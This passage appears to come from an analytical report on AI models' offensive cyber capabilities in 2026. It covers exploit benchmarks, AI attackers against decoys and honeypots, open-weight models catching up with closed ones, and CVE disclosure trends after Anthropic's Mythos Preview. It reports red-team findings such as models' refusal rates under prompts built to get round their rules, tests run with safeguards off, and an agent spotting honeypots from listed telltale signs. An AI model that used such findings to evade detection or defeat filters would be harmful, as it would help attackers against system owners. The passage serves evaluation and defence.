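| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, which is consistent with Anthropic's account that the older model almost never wrote an exploit unaided. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting additional flaws near the end.

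Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less clear. It built 31% more exploits from the given flaws but captured only 8% more flags, because GPT-5.5 more often got in through a different flaw it found. The researchers were testing whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, so they didn't count those break-ins, although an attacker would. GPT-5.5 also did better on the Linux kernel, the hardest category, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12.

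The figures of 157 and 120 come from tests with the usual protections switched off. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with the protections on, 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's failed. Since most real systems have these protections, Mythos Preview's remaining 45 successes out of 898 are a better guide to what it could do against an up-to-date machine in two hours. More time or several attempts would probably raise that number.

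Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests and gave the model some extra instructions. Only Claude judged the model's exploits, and in a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted two of 58. Neither point could explain a tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but both make the lead over GPT-5.5 less certain.

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on, and every attempt was blocked. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped the model before it had done anything.

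ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is smaller but more demanding. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8 with the standard protections on, and gives partial credit for each of up to 16 stages between triggering a flaw and running the attacker's own code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart.

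### Seven months ahead, or level with GPT-5.5?

Because every benchmark ranks the models slightly differently, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index. Its method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from all the scores together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch then fitted a trend line to the results since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

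Nearly all the benchmarks in the index measure attacks on known flaws or small test systems. Epoch found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve, so the 7-month figure is weak evidence about discovery. Epoch also had to rely on some scores that developers published for their own models.

Some test results supported people who said in the spring that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which AISI later raised to three, the same as Mythos Preview's score in April.

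AISI's early results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing's members received a stronger version. That version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which GPT-5.5 had not done. So AISI's well-known April figures, three of ten attempts and 22 steps, describe a weaker model than the one Glasswing's members were using.

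Some of the benchmarks were also too easy. In CyberGym, a model has to crash a program using a known flaw, and Epoch estimated that about 5% of the tasks are impossible because their descriptions are too vague. A much better model can therefore beat one that scores 90% by only a few points. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which came out later, left more room for improvement and showed a wider gap between models.

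OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with the filters that blocked every attempt in ExploitGym. The lack of a catastrophe after it went on sale, which Epoch mentions as another of the sceptics' arguments, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if attackers had the same model without those filters.

### What defenders would change

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Even modest defences could greatly reduce a model's chance of completing all 32 steps. The hypothetical model that gets through each step 98% of the time has a 52% chance of finishing. If defenders noticed and stopped 5% of its steps, that chance would drop to about 10%.

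*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put AI attackers against AI defenders, with uneven results. One defender removed malicious software, tightened the firewall, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it by minute 48. In another contest, the attacker took over 11 machines both with and without a defender. The defender noticed the attack early but didn't replace the stolen passwords, left the monitoring software on its default settings and locked itself out. Human security teams make the same mistakes, so a range with a bad defender may be as realistic as one with a good defender.

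Models seem to be improving more slowly at evading detection than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at nearly everything except evading detection, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. This fits the NCSC's finding in March that models' attacks were noisy.

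Two tests used real systems or copies of them instead of ranges. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025) wrote that purpose-built agents could do better than most of the professionals at a fraction of the cost. The skill of 2025 models therefore extended beyond artificial networks. AISI has also run several frontier models against a copy of its own systems, including the detection software, and every model found something worth fixing. Finding a weakness in a monitored system is still much easier than taking it over undetected.

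### Decoys

Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, says today's models are bad at attacking actively defended networks. He told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that AI attackers click on decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for an expert human. A decoy might be a fake password file that sets off an alarm when opened, because no employee has any reason to open it. Horizon3 sells security products to defenders, and it sponsored the interview.

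The company's own summary of the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a lower figure, with the 21 models taking 78.5% of the decoys on average. Only the top four took 92%, and the most cautious took 61%. The 37% comes from an earlier study of 47 professionals by other researchers.

The models in the study also answered 174 written questions rather than attacking a network. Each question showed something an intruder might see, such as a list of files, and the models marked the lines they would try to exploit. When a model wrote in its reasoning that a line looked like a trap, it still marked the line 73% of the time, but there was no penalty for marking a decoy. Models marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the humans. They marked decoys at almost the same rate as real weaknesses, so they may simply have marked more lines of every kind.

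Horizon3 concluded that better models were no harder to fool, but in its figures each newer version of a model fell for fewer decoys than the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of the decoys, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell for 82% and GPT-5.5 for 72%. This comparison covers only five models, all of which did worse than the humans. Mythos Preview was not in the study.

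The study also found that humans went after 22% fewer real weaknesses when decoys were present, but the models went after both the decoys and the real weaknesses. Horizon3 therefore recommends using decoys to raise alarms rather than to distract attackers. An alarm helps only if someone responds to it properly, and the second AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did not.

Decoys look more promising as a distraction in tests where agents act for themselves. Tracebit (2026), a company that promotes decoys, ran attacking agents in a cloud system, with about ten runs for each model and scenario. It concluded that decoys used up the agents' time and money and diverted some of them from their targets. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents lured into a decoy machine never exploited the real target in 15 tasks. Unlike a model marking lines on a page, an agent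 working through a system step by step can use up its budget on a decoy.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the decoys, because few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally well-protected system that has none (*Optional Traps*, 2026). Attackers can also adapt. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attacking agent recognised 97% of a set of honeypots (whole decoy systems) when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% when they didn't. The honeypots were open-source, so anyone could study them for such signs. A company that makes its own decoys would probably fool more agents.

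### Results from June to November

The strongest models released after Mythos Preview did better than it, first by a little and then by a lot. Testers have run most of these models on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish.

| Model | Attacks completed on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
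| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% |

The last three scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which warns that each company's results are based on different tasks. Anthropic's models can therefore be compared only roughly with OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores rose from 29.2% to 76.3% in seven months, though some of the increase may be due to changes in the tasks. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos 5 "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit-building.

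Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, because such tasks trigger its safeguards. Opus 5.5 is harder to reconcile with a policy of restricting the strongest models, because with its safeguards off it scores higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations.

Irregular ran the most thorough outside test, giving GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The challenges had no planted flaws, so the model often had to find previously unknown ones. It solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered several zero-days in widely used products, including a database system. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top difficulty category. Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

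OpenAI made a stronger claim. It said that in tests led by its own experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and used a page the user opened to run commands on the computer. Both accounts may be accurate, because the targets were different and the effort probably was too. But OpenAI's top rating for the model depends on its success against "well-protected systems", where the outside evidence is weakest.

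Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57.2 a few months earlier, so the benchmark was useful for measuring the best models for less than half a year. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, since the flaws were public, so it tested the model on 20 newer flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra still did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol.

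### How soon open models catch up

AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each new open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

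The lower figure comes from short exercises and the higher one from ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 (February) on the exercises, but on the range called The Last Ones it matched only Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI is less confident in the range result because it has few ranges.

Kimi K3, which followed in July, was the strongest open-weight model that governments had tested by then. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. Opus 4.6, released a little over five months earlier, had averaged 16, so the time lag was about the same as before. Kimi K3 also finished the attack once in ten attempts, which Opus 4.6 never did. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times out of ten.

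Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 on 24%, but it didn't manage to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models did so on an average of 20. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers ran the closed models with their safeguards off, so Kimi K3 wasn't compared with the versions ordinary customers can use.

The best tool available to an attacker depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters behind those refusals, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may still get some help from Astra, which is much stronger than Kimi K3. An attacker who runs Kimi K3 privately gets help every time, though that help is weaker.

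Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. According to AISI, one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. It may be better value even if only one network in many is weak enough for it to break into.

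If the gap of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal ability would have been due between August and November 2026, close to the six months that Stamos predicted in April. AISI warned against assuming this, because the gap was measured on earlier models, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and had not caught up with it at building exploits. With a gap of seven months, an owner who installs patches every three months would have had time for only two rounds.

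## Records of disclosed flaws before and after a launch

The public record of CVEs is the best place to check whether defenders found more flaws in real software once they had Mythos Preview, because it gives a publication date for every disclosed flaw and usually a severity rating. Tests don't measure this, since they only show what a model can do when someone sets it a task.

### The rise in 2026

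Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and Linux. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) showed it rising further, to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. These multiples shift slightly as issuers revise the ratings of old CVEs. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026) had put June at more than 3.5 times the old record, but the revised figure is a little over three times.

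A wider count, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), covers every organisation that issues CVEs.

| Month | All CVEs published | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| February 2026 | 4,417 | 1,905 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
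| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The count for April, the month of the announcement, was slightly lower than for March. About four-fifths of the increase between February and November came after May. By then GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 followed during the summer, so many of the people looking for flaws were using something other than Mythos Preview.

The number of CVEs was also growing before any of these models existed. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, published in July, found that the growth sped up in October 2022. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific issuers had recently accelerated, and the company pointed out that people decide what becomes a CVE and how quickly. After Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals without making Linux any less safe. The monthly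 total more than doubled between June and November, which weakens the company's doubt about a flood, but its warning that the numbers depend on people's decisions still applies.

### More money for searching

The rise doesn't measure the model's skill alone, because spending on searches rose at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of scanning and Mythos Preview finds two. A company that switches to Mythos Preview and raises its spending from $10,000 to $100,000 a month would go from finding 10 flaws a month to finding 200. Only a factor of two in that twentyfold increase comes from the better model, and the rest comes from the extra spending.

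Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits, enough for four trillion input tokens at $25 per million. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a model could read the FreeBSD kernel more than 50,000 times with those credits, though partners also had to pay for output. OpenAI started a similar programme for defenders in May.

Epoch AI therefore did not determine how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage more likely came from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

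### What Anthropic reported in May

On 22 May Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners had not yet published most of them, so outsiders can't check the figure. Mozilla, one of the partners, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, but Anthropic didn't say whether Mozilla had searched equally hard both times.

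Anthropic reported that its model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical. This is lower than the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic reported at launch. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, the number Anthropic expected to end up with.

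Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Ottenheimer's comparison of 75 fixes with 23,019 flaws was too harsh, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) also called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

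Anthropic explained that most of the 90-day period for fixing the flaws remained and that some maintainers patch without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

### What had changed by November

The bottleneck was still there five months later. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its open-source work, covering all severities and all its models.

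| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 (1,862 after review, 3,225 without it) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That share was no higher than in May, although many of the newer reports had arrived only recently.

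The 94.2% rate is a generous measure of success. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. In curl's case, most of the scanner's reports described real mistakes but few described vulnerabilities. The rate is also a poor guide to the 31,590 findings that nobody had reviewed, since Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

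Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, has followed these figures since April. In September, his article *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some maintainers may underrate flaws in their own code, but in May the outside firms had also given lower ratings than the model. This makes it harder to accept Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos Preview is good at judging severity.

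Garrity's November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less fair. It compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which had never reached a maintainer, and calls the result a "staggering failure". The 217 come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, while Anthropic's totals include 629 patches. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic withholds most details of a ledger entry until its disclosure period ends.

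The update also reports that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a bug that matches another of its own findings, so it had been counting some flaws more than once. Garrity instead took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them unreported. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries, so the figure of 37,966 probably overstates the number of separate flaws too. Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence that different people find the same flaws.

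Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by passing more of the checking to maintainers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. From January 2027, it plans to wait only 30 days before disclosing high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Attackers will have less time to find those flaws while they are still secret, but volunteers, who have so far fixed about one report in eight, will have to work faster.

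### Firms with access and firms without it

None of these totals shows what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to estimate that in a study published in November. He followed 13 firms with early access: the 11 launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies controlled from China, so none of the 267 could have joined the programme.

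His method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same period. Microsoft publishes far more CVEs than Tenda, but that doesn't matter if the two would have grown at the same rate without the model. The Chinese firms' growth then stands in for what would have happened to the Glasswing firms anyway. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the average Glasswing firm published 29.2 vulnerabilities a month, and after the launch it published 115.5. The Chinese firms together went from 157.2 to 192.7. A rough version of the calculation is:

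effect = (115.5 ÷ 29.2) ÷ (192.7 ÷ 157.2) = 3.96 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.2

Mosk's own estimate based on total counts is close to this, at about 3.1 times as many disclosures. His main estimate is lower, at 2.2 times, or about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. It uses percentage growth at each firm, so Microsoft and Google, which published most of the extra flaws, don't dominate it. The lower figure is a better guide to how access affected a typical member.

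In this kind of study, the two groups should move together until the event. They did from October to February, within the margin of error. But the Glasswing firms' disclosures nearly doubled in March 2026, before the announcement. Normally that would suggest that the groups were already drifting apart for some other reason, but the partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, so March falls partly in the period with access. Mosk therefore measured his month-by-month changes from February. He still counts March as "before" in his main estimate, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

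As a check, he pretended that the launch had happened in April 2025 and found no effect. The result changed little when he left out any one of the 13 firms or allowed the Glasswing firms to follow their own upward trend. He also checked whether the Chinese authorities had begun to hold flaws back, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison, and found that Chinese vendors were publishing more than before.

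### How much of the effect belongs to Mythos

These groups differed in more than their access to Mythos Preview. American firms could also buy Opus 4.6 from February, GPT-5.5 from April and stronger models later in the year, whereas Chinese firms relied on domestic models. The Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was largest from June onwards, when more of those models were available. Mosk acknowledged that his estimate compares access to Mythos with whatever tools the other firms had. It also includes the effects of the free credits and attention that came with membership, so it doesn't separate the effect of access from the effect of spending.

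Mosk tried to separate the effect of Opus 4.6 by allowing the Glasswing firms a second jump in February. The effect from April onwards then fell from about 120% to about 63%, with another 57% dating from February. This split probably attributes too much to Opus 4.6, because only February and March distinguish the two jumps, and the partners already had Mythos Preview in March. When Mosk used total counts, nearly all of the effect was still attributed to Mythos. He can't say precisely how much of the effect was due to each model.

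A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gave a much smaller effect, about 40%, and the evidence for it was weaker. These firms are a better match in one respect, because they could buy the same public models. But Mosk could use only April and May, because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June.

He treated all 26 as having no access before then, which is doubtful because Anthropic had also given the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch. Cloudflare, an internet-services company, is one of the 26, and Anthropic named it in May as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview. If other firms in the comparison group also had access, the 40% is too low.

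The figures for individual firms show how uneven the change was.

| Firm | Group in Mosk's study | Monthly average, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Early access | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | Early access | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | Early access | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Early access | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
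| Oracle | Other non-Chinese | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Cloudflare | Other non-Chinese | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Oracle's jump after May was larger than that of any firm in the table with early access. Anthropic didn't name the new members, so Oracle may have gained access in June or may have used other models. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but published no CVEs in April or May. It runs its software on its own machines, so customers usually don't need to install a patch when it fixes a bug. CVE counts therefore miss much of what Glasswing found.

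### Who found the flaws, and who fixed them

The firms' own security teams, which had the model, went from about 4 credited finds a month per firm to 32. This rise is the most direct evidence that Mythos Preview helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders went up from about 18 a month per firm to 54. Mosk couldn't identify who found the rest. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members or for Anthropic, but as far as he could tell, most didn't have access to the model, and many had not been credited with any flaw in 2024. They were presumably using public models, or had started because looking for flaws had suddenly become popular.

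High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra disclosures were not mainly trivial bugs. Flaws that only someone who understands the program's purpose can recognise, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a crash can confirm. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the extra disclosures were not mainly old reports that companies had been keeping back, many of which would have waited for months.

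Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They may have switched because they no longer thought it worthwhile to compete with a company's own model. If so, software that Mythos never examined also became somewhat safer.

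The evidence for this move is weaker than the percentages suggest. For a researcher who mainly studied Glasswing code, the fall is about one flaw in that code every two years. These researchers' output there was already drifting down in 2025, before the launch. The Glasswing firms also received more reports from outsiders overall, because newcomers sent in so many.

Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He used the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, because they include the dates when it reported each flaw and when the maker released a fix. Teams that distribute versions of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

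These figures cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. Thirteen firms each publishing 36 extra flaws a month would publish about 470 a month in total, but Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 in the first weeks. Publishing them all at that rate would take about 21 months, although flaws in online services such as Cloudflare's may never be published. Large companies with paid engineers seem to have kept up with the reports they accepted, while the open-source volunteers in Anthropic's figures did not.

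### Were attackers using the extra flaws?

Every disclosure also tells attackers about a flaw. Mosk checked which of the flaws appeared in two public lists of flaws known to have been exploited. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

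This sounds like good news about attacks, but a larger number of disclosures can produce it without any change in what attackers do. Suppose the firms used to publish 1,000 flaws over some period and attackers exploited 14. Now the firms publish 2.8 times as many and attackers still exploit 14:

before: 14 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4%

after: 14 ÷ 2,800 = 0.5%

The share has fallen by 0.9 points, but the number of exploited flaws hasn't changed, so a lower share can't show that there were fewer attacks. The factor of 2.8 in this example is realistic, because Mosk estimates that disclosures rose by a factor of 2.2 for the typical firm and 3.1 in total. Mosk himself attributed the fall to dilution.

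The number of exploited flaws is a better measure, and it didn't change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk compared this rate with that of the 26 non-Chinese firms, because attacks on Chinese products come to light too slowly. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after publication, whereas for the Glasswing firms it usually appeared by the day of publication.

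Relative to those 26 firms, the share of flaws exploited within three months fell by 1.2 percentage points from 1.9%. Mosk estimated that disclosures rose by at least two-thirds over that shorter period. A two-thirds rise alone would lower the share to about 1.1%, which would explain 0.8 of the 1.2 points. The rest of the drop would require attackers to have exploited fewer flaws, and Mosk estimates that they exploited about a third fewer. But his margin of error runs from a fall of roughly two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%, so the decline in exploited flaws could easily be chance.

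Mosk wrote that his counts rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms. That is true for flaws exploited within two or three months, but not for those exploited within one month, where the margin of error extends to more than two and a half times the earlier number. The counts are too small to show a moderate change in either direction.

The extra flaws scored about the same as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers apparently had more flaws to choose from but didn't carry out noticeably more attacks, as one would expect if something other than finding flaws, such as operators' time, limited their work. Attackers also didn't have Mythos Preview during these months, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would do with an equally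 good model.

In a similar count for Anthropic alone, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it could trace to the company by November. Garrity took this as evidence against "the danger narrative". But about 1% of all CVEs are exploited within a few months, so one would expect about four among 442, and two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in five. The count also can't test Anthropic's warning, which was about attackers finding flaws with such a model, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic found first and reported.

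### Fewer zero-days, or only a smaller share?

Mosk found that the fall was concentrated in zero-days, which he defined as flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting by the day of publication. Before the launch, about 1.2% of the Glasswing firms' flaws were zero-days. That share fell by about 70% compared with the Chinese firms and by about 60% compared with the 26 others.

If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the benefit should appear in zero-days. But the zero-day figure is another share of a growing total, so the same objection applies. The number of zero-days did not fall detectably. His estimate is a fall of about 30%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly three-quarters to a rise of more than 80%.

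Another difficulty is that many zero-days come to light because a security team notices an attack and works out how the intruder got in. When a model finds a flaw by reading code, almost by definition nobody has yet seen an attacker use it. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share even if attackers know as many secret flaws as before. Mosk adjusted for each flaw's type and severity but couldn't adjust for how it was found, and he acknowledged that the share falls "almost mechanically".

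In his abstract, Mosk nevertheless concludes that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That is literally true, since defenders fixed flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting. But the fixes improve security only if attackers would otherwise have found some of those flaws, which is the question of overlap that Rescorla and Ozment argued about. Mosk is more careful in the body of the paper, where he says he has shown the premise of this benefit but not the benefit itself.

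A real effect may take longer to appear. Attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and secret exploits often last for years, as Ablon and Bogart found. The comparison with the 26 firms also covers only two months, and the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. With so few, the monthly count is often two or six by chance, so even a halving would be hard to recognise in that time.

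### Attacks nobody saw, patches nobody installed

Both lists record when somebody publicly reported exploitation, not when it began. They miss attacks that no one notices, which may include a spy agency's quiet use of a flaw. The Glasswing firms' own security teams also detect some of the exploitation the lists record, but Mosk got similar results with the US government's list alone, which depends less on any one company.

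The choice of firms also limits how far the results apply. Anthropic picked companies that make some of the world's most widely used software and have large security teams. These companies can probably turn a model's reports into fixes faster than a small firm that makes hospital equipment. One or two unusual companies can also change the results considerably in a sample of only 13, which is why Mosk called the fall in the share of exploited flaws suggestive rather than established.

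His data also end when the software maker releases a fix. As with the FreeBSD flaw, the Glasswing firms' extra disclosures helped only the owners who installed the patches. A company that uses these firms' products and was already behind on patching now has more than twice as many patches to install, and CVE records don't show whether it caught up.

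## Records of exploited flaws and of cybercrime

System owners who fell behind on patching in 2026 left attackers more published flaws to choose from. Lists of exploited flaws, investigations of break-ins, counts of ransomware victims and criminals' own conversations give some idea of whether attackers took advantage. Through June, these records mostly continue trends that began before 2026. Some rise sharply from late summer, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects more activity by attackers rather than changes in counting.

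### How a flaw gets onto a list

CISA began its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2021 and gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing the flaws in it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence of a real attack. Because each entry makes work for the federal government, the list leans toward software that federal agencies use. Mosk found that CISA had listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, but 6% of those in Chinese products and 16% of those in products from the thousands of vendors outside his comparison groups.

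VulnCheck gathers reports of exploitation from anyone who publishes them and dates each flaw by the first report. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one of them (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). CISA was first for only 19, while Patchstack, which specialises in add-ons for WordPress websites, was first for 70. VulnCheck also runs "canaries", real machines with known flaws that it puts online to see who attacks them. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against the canaries, and CISA had listed 12 of those.

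A flaw can join a list of exploited flaws years after it was first attacked, so many additions in one month do not always mean that attackers were unusually active that month. On 26 August, CISA added six flaws to its list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*. One of them, in a Microsoft database product, had had a patch for seven years, and another dated from 2015.

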